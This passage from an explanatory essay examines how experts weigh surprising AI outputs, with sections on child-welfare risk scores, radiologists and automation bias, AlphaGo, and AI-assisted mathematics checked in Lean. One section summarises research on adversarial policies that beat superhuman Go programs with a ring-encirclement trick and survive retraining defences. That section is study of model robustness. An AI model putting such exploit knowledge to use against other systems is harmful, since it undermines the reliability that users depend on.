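| Of those, reported again within two months | 3 | 3 |
| In danger among all 100 | 13 | 31 |

The county sees only the 10 children whom investigators found and the 3 whom someone reported again, so its records are identical in both cases. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), an evaluation for the county, counted a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. By that standard, 57 of the 60 decisions look accurate in both cases, but only 39 would actually be accurate if the tool were wrong.

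Retraining the model on these records wouldn't solve the problem, because a model trained only on the investigated reports would put the risk at 25%, which is wrong in both cases. The screeners get even less feedback than the model would. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that screeners were not told what happened to any family after they made a recommendation, whether or not the county investigated. A screener can therefore see low scores that surprise them for years without finding out whether to believe them, whereas participants in experiments often see the right answer after each case.

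The county could investigate a random sample of low-scoring reports, but that would put families through investigations partly for the sake of the data. It could also use an outcome that doesn't depend on the decision to investigate. *Better Together?* reports a randomised trial of a similar tool elsewhere that used hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigates. Admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases went to teams with access to the tool, although those teams investigated no more families overall. The teams didn't follow the scores mechanically, and the paper estimates that they did better than the tool would have done alone.

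### Other counties and subtler errors

That trial suggests good overrides aren't unique to Allegheny County, but staff elsewhere may handle scores differently. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado, for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* The caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. When a score conflicted with their decision, they tended to say that the algorithm relied too much on the past or lacked context, and they seldom changed their minds. The Allegheny workers gave similar reasons, often with good evidence. But a caseworker can raise these objections to any score, including a correct one, so they justify an override only when she can name the missing fact.

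The fault in Allegheny County was also unusually easy to work around, because the correct history was in the database. A biased score, however, may match all the records a screener can see. Suppose two parents have the same addiction and pose the same risk, but one goes to a public clinic and the other pays for private treatment. Only the first parent's treatment appears in the county's records, so that family may get a higher score. A screener who checks the records will find the treatment and conclude that the score is right.

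*Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises an analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union that found higher scores for households with disabled residents. To find such a pattern, someone would have to compare many families with similar scores and see how their children fared, because no single case file would show it. The county usually doesn't know how children fared in families it never visited.

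## Radiologists who disagree with an AI reading

To check an AI's reading, a radiologist often has only the image the AI has already analysed, whereas a child-protection screener can compare a surprising score with the family's records and the caller's account. After the radiologist has formed an opinion, the AI may circle a spot she had passed over or show a 31% chance of a disease she had ruled out, usually without giving a reason.

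A radiologist who disagrees with an AI reading may never learn which reading was correct. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) point out in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that most chest conditions have no definitive test. Doctors can confirm an enlarged heart, for example, only with more imaging, surgery or an autopsy. Where a test does exist, whether a patient gets it depends partly on the radiologist's recommendation, so the selective-labels problem applies here too.

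### Three departments in one hospital

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, spent ten months watching 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. The radiologists worked in three departments, each with its own AI tool. They formed an opinion before opening the AI's result, and in every department their opinion differed from the AI's in most cases.

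The lung specialists searched CT scans, which show the body in thin slices, for nodules, small lumps that might be cancer. Their AI circled possible nodules. When a circle surprised them, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked at older scans. One radiologist found three circles he hadn't expected. After checking them, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. These checks took extra time, but the radiologists felt surer of their final diagnosis, even when they overruled the AI.

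The breast specialists each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on most. They glanced at the AI's unexpected marks and usually dismissed them. They also ignored the absence of marks, since they wouldn't cancel a biopsy just because the AI had flagged nothing. One radiologist called a woman back about a spot the AI had not marked, and a colleague later judged it benign. The AI may have been right, but only years of follow-up could have confirmed it.

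The children's radiologists estimated how mature a child's skeleton was by comparing an X-ray of the hand with textbook pictures, one for each year of age. Their AI gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", which puzzled them because they reported only whole years. They could check the AI's answers only against the same X-ray and textbook, so they looked again and rarely changed their minds. Developers had a way to highlight the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the algorithm's estimate, but the hospital's version didn't include it.

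Time pressure explains part of the difference between the departments. The kind of advice probably mattered too. A circle shows lung specialists where to look, and they may then see for themselves that they missed something. Finding nodules was also one of the hardest parts of their job. The breast specialists struggled more with deciding whether a spot was malignant, and a mark with no explanation doesn't help much with that. A bone age estimate only gives radiologists an answer that competes with their own, without showing them where to look.

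The lung specialists clearly gave the AI's results more thought, but Lebovitz and colleagues did not measure whose diagnoses were correct, so their study can't show that patients benefited.

### Counting the same shadow twice

Agarwal and colleagues measured performance by asking 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI, an academic system from 2019, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used no other information. Five chest specialists also assessed every patient, and their average opinion counted as the correct answer. Accuracy therefore means agreement with these specialists, so if the AI was right where they were wrong, its score fell.

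The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' assessments and the AI's by 18%, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their error by 4%. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when it gave a condition a probability near zero, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability.

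The radiologists seem to have given the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as separate evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had read.

Suppose 10% of patients have some condition, and a faint shadow is four times as common in patients who have it as in patients who don't. Before looking, a radiologist should put the odds at 1 to 9. The shadow makes them 4 to 9, or 31%. The AI has detected the same shadow and also displays 31%. If it has detected nothing else, the display gives her no new information and she should stay at 31%. If she treats the display as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and gets 16 to 9, or 64%.

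But suppose the AI has detected a different sign that she missed, one equally telling and unrelated to the shadow. It still displays 31%, but the right answer is now 64%.

In the model that best fitted the radiologists' answers, they behaved roughly as if

log-odds with the AI = 0.26 × (the AI's evidence) + 0.88 × (log-odds from their own reading)

where log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Someone who combined the two correctly would give each a weight of 1 and count only the part of the AI's evidence that her own reading lacked. The table applies the weight of 0.26 to the example and, for simplicity, leaves the radiologist's own reading at full weight.

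| | Right answer | Double counting, full weight on the AI | Double counting, weight of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI detected the same shadow | 31% | 64% | 39% |
| The AI detected a different sign | 64% | 64% | 39% |

*Worked example: the chance of disease after a radiologist at 31% sees an AI prediction of 31%.*

Giving the AI's reading a low weight limits the error from double counting, but it also discards most of the information the AI could have added. The radiologist moves too far when the AI's reading reflects evidence she has already counted and not far enough when it reflects new evidence, much like the merchants who averaged with a fixed weight.

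Double counting can even move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the shadow is dark enough to make her 60% sure, and the AI gives a probability of 31%, which is lower than it usually gives for such shadows. This should make her less sure. But 31% is well above the 10% she would expect for a random patient, so if she treats it as separate evidence, her estimate rises to 68%, even with the low weight.

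Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how double counting would affect them, then checked how the AI had actually changed the radiologists' error. This error, the distance between the reported probability and the right answer (0 or 1), averaged about 0.22.

| Effect of treating the AI as separate evidence | Share of readings | Change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, and not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
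| Right direction, but too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes almost cancel, which is why there was no gain on average.

Even so, 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted which ones. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin in which radiologists gained more if their beliefs about their own accuracy were better calibrated. The break-even rule would predict this, since a radiologist can't apply it without knowing how often she herself is right.

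### Wrong suggestions in mammograms

Radiologists can also rely on an AI too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the standard BI-RADS categories, which help doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the experimenters made 12 of the next 40 incorrect.

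| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from RSNA's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), which adds that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice.

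Every reading came with a suggestion, so the table doesn't show how these radiologists would have done alone, but it does show that they didn't just copy the suggestions. If the percentages apply to the 40 later mammograms, the inexperienced group was right about 62% of the time and the very experienced group about 71%. Accepting every suggestion would have made them right 70% of the time. The inexperienced group therefore rejected a fair number of correct suggestions and accepted most of the incorrect ones.

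The ten correct suggestions at the start would have misled a rational reader too. If she initially thinks the system is equally likely to be right 90% or 70% of the time, and can tell that the first ten suggestions are correct, she should then put the chance that it is right 90% of the time at 93%. In fact, it was right on 70% of the remaining cases. The review *Augmentation or erosion* also warns against applying the figures to ordinary practice, because the system was simulated.

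The experiment can be reconciled with the finding that radiologists give AI too little weight. That finding describes an average over many readings, and the AI made the same radiologists worse in a large share of them. The AI in that research also gave probabilities, which a radiologist can move slightly towards. The experiment used categories, which she is more likely to accept or reject outright, and accepting them is easier after the AI has been right every time.

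Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study in which nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. The most experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

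### Cancers that a commercial system missed

More recent experiments have used real software and the mistakes it actually makes. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to judge 60 mammograms. Six weeks later, they judged the same mammograms again with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas and scored them from 0 to 100.

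The set included 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark. The median reader caught 71% of them without the AI and 39% with it. Perhaps some readers took the absence of a mark as reassurance. An unmarked mammogram doesn't look like a recommendation, so readers may not notice that they are following one.

The AI had also wrongly marked 14 mammograms of women without cancer. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these women with the AI, up from 21% without it, although wrong marks might be expected to cause more false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the published study, describes one normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without the AI, and two did with it. A score of 35 may have calmed readers who were already worried.

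Both results could also have arisen because readers were less willing to call women back in the second round, which would make them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms whatever the AI marked. Every reader used the AI in that round, so the design can't separate this explanation from an effect of the marks. Eye tracking showed that readers' eyes settled on fewer points when they viewed the missed cancers with the AI, but the rate fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, which seems too small to explain such a large fall in detection. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and then dismissed it.

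AI can also draw radiologists' attention to lesions. Hall (2025) reports on a study in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without an AI. With it, they looked longer at the areas containing lesions and were better at ranking mammograms by likelihood of cancer (their AUC was 4% higher). Their rates of catching cancers and clearing healthy women did not change.

### Whether heatmaps expose a bad model

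An explanation might help a radiologist judge whether a surprising AI reading is right. For images, the explanation is usually a heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that most influenced the model.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested heatmaps in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, including one that tended to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

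| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about eleven points. Adding heatmaps recovered about two of those points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of these clinicians were not radiologists, and someone can use a heatmap to spot a bad model only if they know which parts of an X-ray should matter.

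A later experiment had a more hopeful result. From March to June 2024, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with an AI, then with the AI and heatmaps, for *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the AI's advice came first, radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

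The two experiments tested different faults. Jabbour and colleagues' biased models used the wrong features, so the clinicians had to realise that a highlighted area was irrelevant. Pesapane and colleagues changed the recommendation after the AI had produced it. If the heatmaps still came from the unaltered model, they may have conflicted with the false advice and helped the radiologists recognise it, whereas a genuine mistake would produce a matching heatmap. Practice may also have helped the radiologists, who were seeing the same mammograms for the third time, at least a month after the second.

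So heatmaps are better supported as a way to catch a recommendation that doesn't fit the image than as a way to catch a model that has learned the wrong thing. The pneumonia model had learned the wrong thing about asthma, and the doctors found the error by examining a general rule, which a heatmap for one patient doesn't show.

### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence that AI can help in practice comes from a randomised trial of mammography screening among 105,934 women in Sweden, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). In the standard group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. In the other group, an AI first assessed the mammograms to determine whether one or two radiologists would read them. It also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

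| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI programme detected a larger share of cancers, with less reading work and no more false alarms. The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the AI programme was not meaningfully worse on this measure, and it did. These figures imply that screening with AI found roughly 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard screening about 5.0. The larger share therefore came mostly from finding more cancers at screening, and only slightly from fewer appearing afterwards. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found only at a later screening, or might never have caused harm.

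The radiologists must have read differently, because sending some mammograms to one radiologist instead of two can't by itself find more cancers. The AI's marks may have changed how they read, or they may have been more alert when they knew that the AI had rated a woman as high risk. The overall figures don't separate these effects or show how often a radiologist was right to accept or reject a surprising mark.

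A programme can improve even when radiologists sometimes rely on the AI too much. Suppose the AI marks 900 of 1,000 cancers and misses 100.

| | Found by standard reading | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 900 cancers the AI marks | 666 (74%) | 765 (85%) |
| 100 cancers the AI misses | 72 (72%) | 40 (40%) |
| All 1,000 cancers | 738 (73.8%) | 805 (80.5%) |

*The totals match the trial's percentages; the division into marked and missed cancers is invented.*

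The harm that overreliance on the AI does in practice depends on how often the AI misses cancers. The British readers faced a set in which it had missed 14 of 40. In the programme, detection of the cancers the AI misses falls about as steeply as it did for those readers, but the programme still finds 67 more cancers overall.

### When a person and an AI do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields. People with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average they did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses appeared mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something went better. Combinations tended to outperform both the person and the AI when the person alone was more accurate than the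 AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

This doesn't conflict with the Swedish trial, which compared radiologists with and without AI and had no AI-only group. Agarwal and colleagues' results fit the pattern well. Their AI outperformed most of the radiologists, and most of them would have done better by copying its readings than by using those readings to inform their own.

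Some researchers conclude that people and AI should handle separate cases instead of working on the same ones. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) reports on an editorial by the physician Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, who also worked on the chest X-ray experiment. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* describes one of their proposals, in which the AI handles routine cases alone and radiologists take the ambiguous or critical ones.

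Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases between radiologists and AI for one common finding on chest X-rays. If a missed diagnosis is very harmful, radiologists should handle about half the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. Hiding a prediction prevents double counting, but it also means that the radiologist can't learn from a surprising one. Where the AI reads alone, no radiologist checks its reading, so a hospital would have to send a random sample of those cases to radiologists to find out what the AI gets wrong.

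The best way to divide cases between radiologists and AI could change if either improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that many more cases should go to radiologists assisted by AI if radiologists correctly combined the AI's reading with their own, though their experiment didn't test whether training could teach this. Rajpurkar, who has a company in the field, told Radiology Today that the evidence on these biases comes from fairly narrow tools, and that systems able to detect many conditions at once might change how well people and AI work together.

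## Go moves and mathematical results that experts did not expect

Experts who watched the most famous Go match between a person and a program often couldn't tell the program's good surprises from its errors, even though surprising moves in Go ought to be easier to judge than surprising readings of a medical scan. A game of Go produces a winner within hours, and anyone can study the record afterwards, whereas a radiologist may wait years to find out who was right about a shadow on a scan.

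In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board. There are far too many possible games to search through, so people rely on patterns and judgement. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history. Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, explains that the program combined a search through continuations with two neural networks, one that suggested moves and one that predicted the winner. AlphaGo learned first from expert games and then by playing against versions of itself. Lee expected to win easily, but AlphaGo won four games to one.

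### Move 37

At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth. Go players call this a shoulder hit and use it to press a stone towards the edge. The defender gets territory along the edge, and the attacker gets influence over the centre. Players normally do this from the fourth line, against a stone on the third. A row of stones on the third line encloses two points of territory per stone, and a row on the fourth encloses three. AlphaGo therefore seemed to offer Lee 50% more territory than usual for too little in return.

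Michael Redmond, a professional commenting live in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently because he thought someone had recorded it wrongly. Lee took an unusually long time to reply. He later said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities until he saw this move. After the game, Redmond called AlphaGo's play beautiful and innovative, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016).

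Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, noted on the same day that AlphaGo had made an exchange at move 15 that players usually save for much later. The shoulder hit later made that exchange work, and AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there.

Google reported after the match that, based on its data, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. That number measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was, since a beginner's blunder would also be very rare in a professional game.

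Stronger programs have since made the move look less mysterious. KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human, would have played the same move after one other exchange, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). But other moves were about as good, Lee's reply was sound, and the estimated chances of winning hardly changed. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, still credits the move with demonstrating the potential of AI. The move probably didn't decide the game, but it showed professionals that a play they would have ruled out was perfectly playable.

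### Game four

By the fourth game, commentators had reason to be careful about calling AlphaGo's moves mistakes. Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer* reports that some had wondered about its strange choices, but these had usually turned out to be merely unusual. In that game, Lee wedged a white stone into the centre of the board at move 78, and AlphaGo's reply was a real mistake.

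WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes tweets in which Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, gave AlphaGo's estimates of its chance of winning. The estimate was around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply only at move 87. AlphaGo then made a series of very bad moves and eventually resigned.

Google gave Lee's move the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played as move 37. That may help explain AlphaGo's mistake, because its search focused on likely continuations and may have spent little effort on this one. David Silver, the lead researcher, said after the game that it was hard to know where a self-taught program would have gaps in its knowledge, or to find them through internal testing alone, beSUCCESS reported.

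Move 78 also looks less impressive now. It won Lee the game because AlphaGo couldn't handle it, but AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo, a stronger program, would have kept a comfortable lead after it.

### How an observer could have told the moves apart

Observers could not judge a move by its rarity, since a 1 in 10,000 move by either player might be brilliant or terrible. AlphaGo's record was a good reason to take its odd moves seriously in general, but it had won all three games before its mistake in the fourth, so observers could not have predicted the mistake from that record.

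When AlphaGo made its mistake, its estimate of its own chances would have misled an observer. The estimate's later fall was informative, but it came four turns after the mistake. Once a program of this kind is behind, its moves deserve more suspicion, because they may work only if the opponent makes a reply that no good player would make. When the program is ahead, sound moves can look bad. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by one and a half points over an 80% chance of winning by twenty. A professional who saw it give up points to make a win more likely might think it had made an error.

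The kind of position was probably the best clue to whether a surprising move by AlphaGo deserved trust. Move 37 depended on a broad judgement about how stones across the whole board would work together many moves later, and programs like AlphaGo are much better at this than people. The fight in game four depended on an exact sequence of moves. Programs are weaker at these, and a strong player can check at least part of the sequence by working through the replies. Trust therefore needed what Lee and See call specificity, with more trust in AlphaGo's overall judgement than in its reading of a sharp fight. This was harder to see at the time, because AlphaGo had handled complicated fighting very well in game three.

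An observer can't tell from the result of a game whether a particular move was good. Google said that an early AlphaGo move in game five looked like a mistake but might be creative. Redmond compared it with the error in game four, and Hassabis said that the program had made a bad mistake early on, but AlphaGo won the game. Observers today can check a move with a different program, which helps as long as the two programs don't share the same fault.

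### What professionals learned afterwards

Professional players soon had programs of their own to study with. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, KataGo chose its own best alternative and estimated the chance of winning after each. The quality index is

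quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

with both chances in percent. If KataGo's choice gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the move scores 97.

The average quality of Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose after 2016. Players also began to depart from previously recorded sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues counted a move as new if it was the first in its game to produce a sequence not found in any earlier recorded game. The quality of these new moves rose the most.

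| | Familiar moves | New moves |
|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman programs | 0 | −0.61 |
| After | +0.60 | +0.50 |

*Quality in percentage points, compared with familiar moves before superhuman programs, calculated from the published estimates. These account for the player and the move number.*

New moves gained 1.1 points and familiar ones 0.6. By these estimates, new moves closed most of the gap with familiar ones but did not become better than them, although Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* gives the impression that they did.

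Players might simply have memorised what the programs did. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at later stages of the game. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence never seen before, yet quality also rose between moves 21 and 50.
- They looked at replies made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer apply. These improved as well.
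- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, as though these had come before 2016. Players' moves still became new earlier in the game, so the players weren't just repeating the programs' discoveries.

These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but memorisation could still play a large role. A player can memorise a program's second choice, or a standard sequence for one corner, and use it even when the full board position is new.

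*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result from 750,990 moves played from 2015 to 2019. Before February 2017, when players could first get a strong program of their own, their moves gave them on average a 2.47 percentage point lower chance of winning than the program's choices would have. The gap then shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30%. Young players improved more than older ones, and the gains were largest early in the game. Players also made fewer big errors, and the worst mistake in a game reduced the chance of winning by 4 to 7 points less than before. The improvement looks more like the result of practice with quick feedback than of watching one famous match.

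AlphaGo may not have started every change in professional play. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the fate of each area of the board depended on the others in games from 1980 to 2026. Professionals now leave more of these connections unresolved, as strong programs do. The increase was fastest just after AlphaGo's victory but began around 2008, when programs were much weaker. Players didn't simply copy the programs, either. For example, they now play slightly closer to the previous move, while a mixed group of tournament programs played farther away than professionals do.

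All these studies use a program to rate moves. If professionals adopted the moves that programs like KataGo rate highly, their scores would rise even in positions where those ratings are wrong. KataGo is so much stronger than any person that its choices must usually be better, and Choi and colleagues also found that better-rated moves led to more wins, which don't depend on a program's ratings. But a move can be best for a program and not for a person who can't follow it up. Players in the kitchen game had this difficulty when they tried the tip.

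### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Chess offers a more direct test of whether experts can learn ideas that surprise them. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its neural network for patterns of activity linked to particular plans. They kept the patterns that they could teach to another program and that contained something absent from human games, then found positions that illustrated each one.

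Four top grandmasters first tried to find the best move in a set of these positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. The first three apparently had 12 positions in each test and the fourth had 16, so their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52. The fourth player improved by only one position. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, and the later positions may have been easier.

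A "correct" answer was the move AlphaZero chose. Schut and colleagues noticed that in the final test the grandmasters often mentioned that move in their comments and then chose another. The grandmasters may have gone back to familiar principles, or they may sometimes have had a good reason for choosing differently.

In one position, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakens the opponent's king, which lets White sacrifice the queen several moves later, so the extra bishop move is useful even though it looks like a wasted turn. After seeing the continuation, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever. He could judge it by playing through the line, which Redmond couldn't do with move 37.

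### Positions that superhuman programs misjudge

Silver's worry about holes also applied to programs much stronger than AlphaGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that researchers trained only to beat KataGo. It lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late to save the ring. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

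People can easily learn to defend against this, so it seemed like something programmers could fix. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences.

KataGo's developer had already added examples of the trick to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues retrained the attacker to win 92% of games, using 8% of the computing power the defence had needed. Another version of the attacker beat a stronger KataGo from May 2024 in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

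They then alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. A new attacker still won 81% of games against the final defender, at a search setting well above the level needed to beat the best humans. Finally, they built a program with a different type of neural network, which also lost to the ring trick. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program then plays only opponents that share its misjudgements.

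None of the defences held, and no later published test seems to show a fix. A novice who knows the trick and sees a ring forming should therefore overrule even a program that could beat a world champion. This follows from the break-even rule, because what matters is the program's accuracy in positions of this kind. The flaw probably has little effect on the quality index, because the index covers only the first 60 moves and such rings rarely appear in ordinary games.

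### A counterexample that is quick to check

Nobody can prove that move 37 was the best move, because a proof would have to cover every way the game could have continued. When a surprising mathematical claim comes with a proof, the claimant's track record matters much less.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps built from polynomials. An example in two dimensions is

(*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *y*², *y*)

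The Jacobian determinant of a map is calculated from its derivatives and measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. For the map (*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *y*², *y*), it is 1 everywhere. This map also has a polynomial inverse, which sends (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*). The conjecture held that every polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere has such an inverse. The map (*x*, *y*) → (*x*², *y*) has no inverse, because it sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0). It doesn't contradict the conjecture, because its determinant is 2*x*, which varies.

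By July 2026, the AI model Fable had helped find a map that contradicts it in three dimensions. The same map, with any extra coordinates left unchanged, is a counterexample in every higher dimension. It does not settle the two-dimensional case.

The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that anyone can verify the result extremely quickly, although a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. A sceptic can use ordinary algebra to confirm that the map's Jacobian determinant is constant and that two different inputs give the same output. She doesn't need to know how the AI found the map or how often the AI is wrong, and her earlier confidence in the conjecture, however well founded, is no longer a reason to doubt the counterexample.

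### The exponent that many expected to be 2

Few surprising results are that easy to check. The usual way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices, or tables of numbers, takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81, and over the following decades researchers lowered the exponent to about 2.37. It can't go below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries. Many researchers expected the limit to be exactly 2. They had no proof, but the exponent had kept falling and nobody knew of anything that would stop it above 2.

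In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

| Exponent | Operations for *n* = 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 billion |
| 2.37 | 3 billion |
| 9/4 | 1 billion |
| 2 | 100 million |

*Rough sizes, ignoring the constant factor that multiplies each one.*

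The two halves of the result need different kinds of checking. In October, OpenAI published a method that achieves 9/4, and outside researchers have since proved that it works. A faster method fits what experts expected. The November proof is for the further claim that no method can do better, which contradicts that expectation. Testing could not establish this claim, because it covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

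Here the proof checker Lean removes much of the need for trust. Mathematicians or AI systems write a statement and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program at Lean's core checks that each step follows from the rules. The check is the same whether the proof came from a famous professor or from an AI that is usually wrong. OpenAI's proof came with a Lean version of the exponent result.

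The break-even formula shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a mathematician is 95% sure that the exponent is 2, and an AI that is right 60% of the time on such questions disagrees. Without a proof, the chance that the AI is right is about 7%, so she would be sensible to ignore it. If a checking procedure that is right 99.99% of the time confirms the AI's answer, the chance rises to 99.8%. Her judgement now depends on the procedure's accuracy, and the AI's poor record hardly matters.

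### What people still have to check

That accuracy accounts for the risk that the formal statement doesn't mean what its readers think. If misstatements lowered the procedure's accuracy to 98%, the mathematician's figure would fall from 99.8% to 72%. As the checker becomes more reliable, misstatements make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

Small conventions can change a statement's meaning. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because there are no negative natural numbers. The rule that (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* fails, since (2 − 3) + 3 is 3. Someone who overlooks this may prove a theorem that looks right but doesn't mean what they intended. A theorem can also be true only because its conditions contradict each other and nothing satisfies them.

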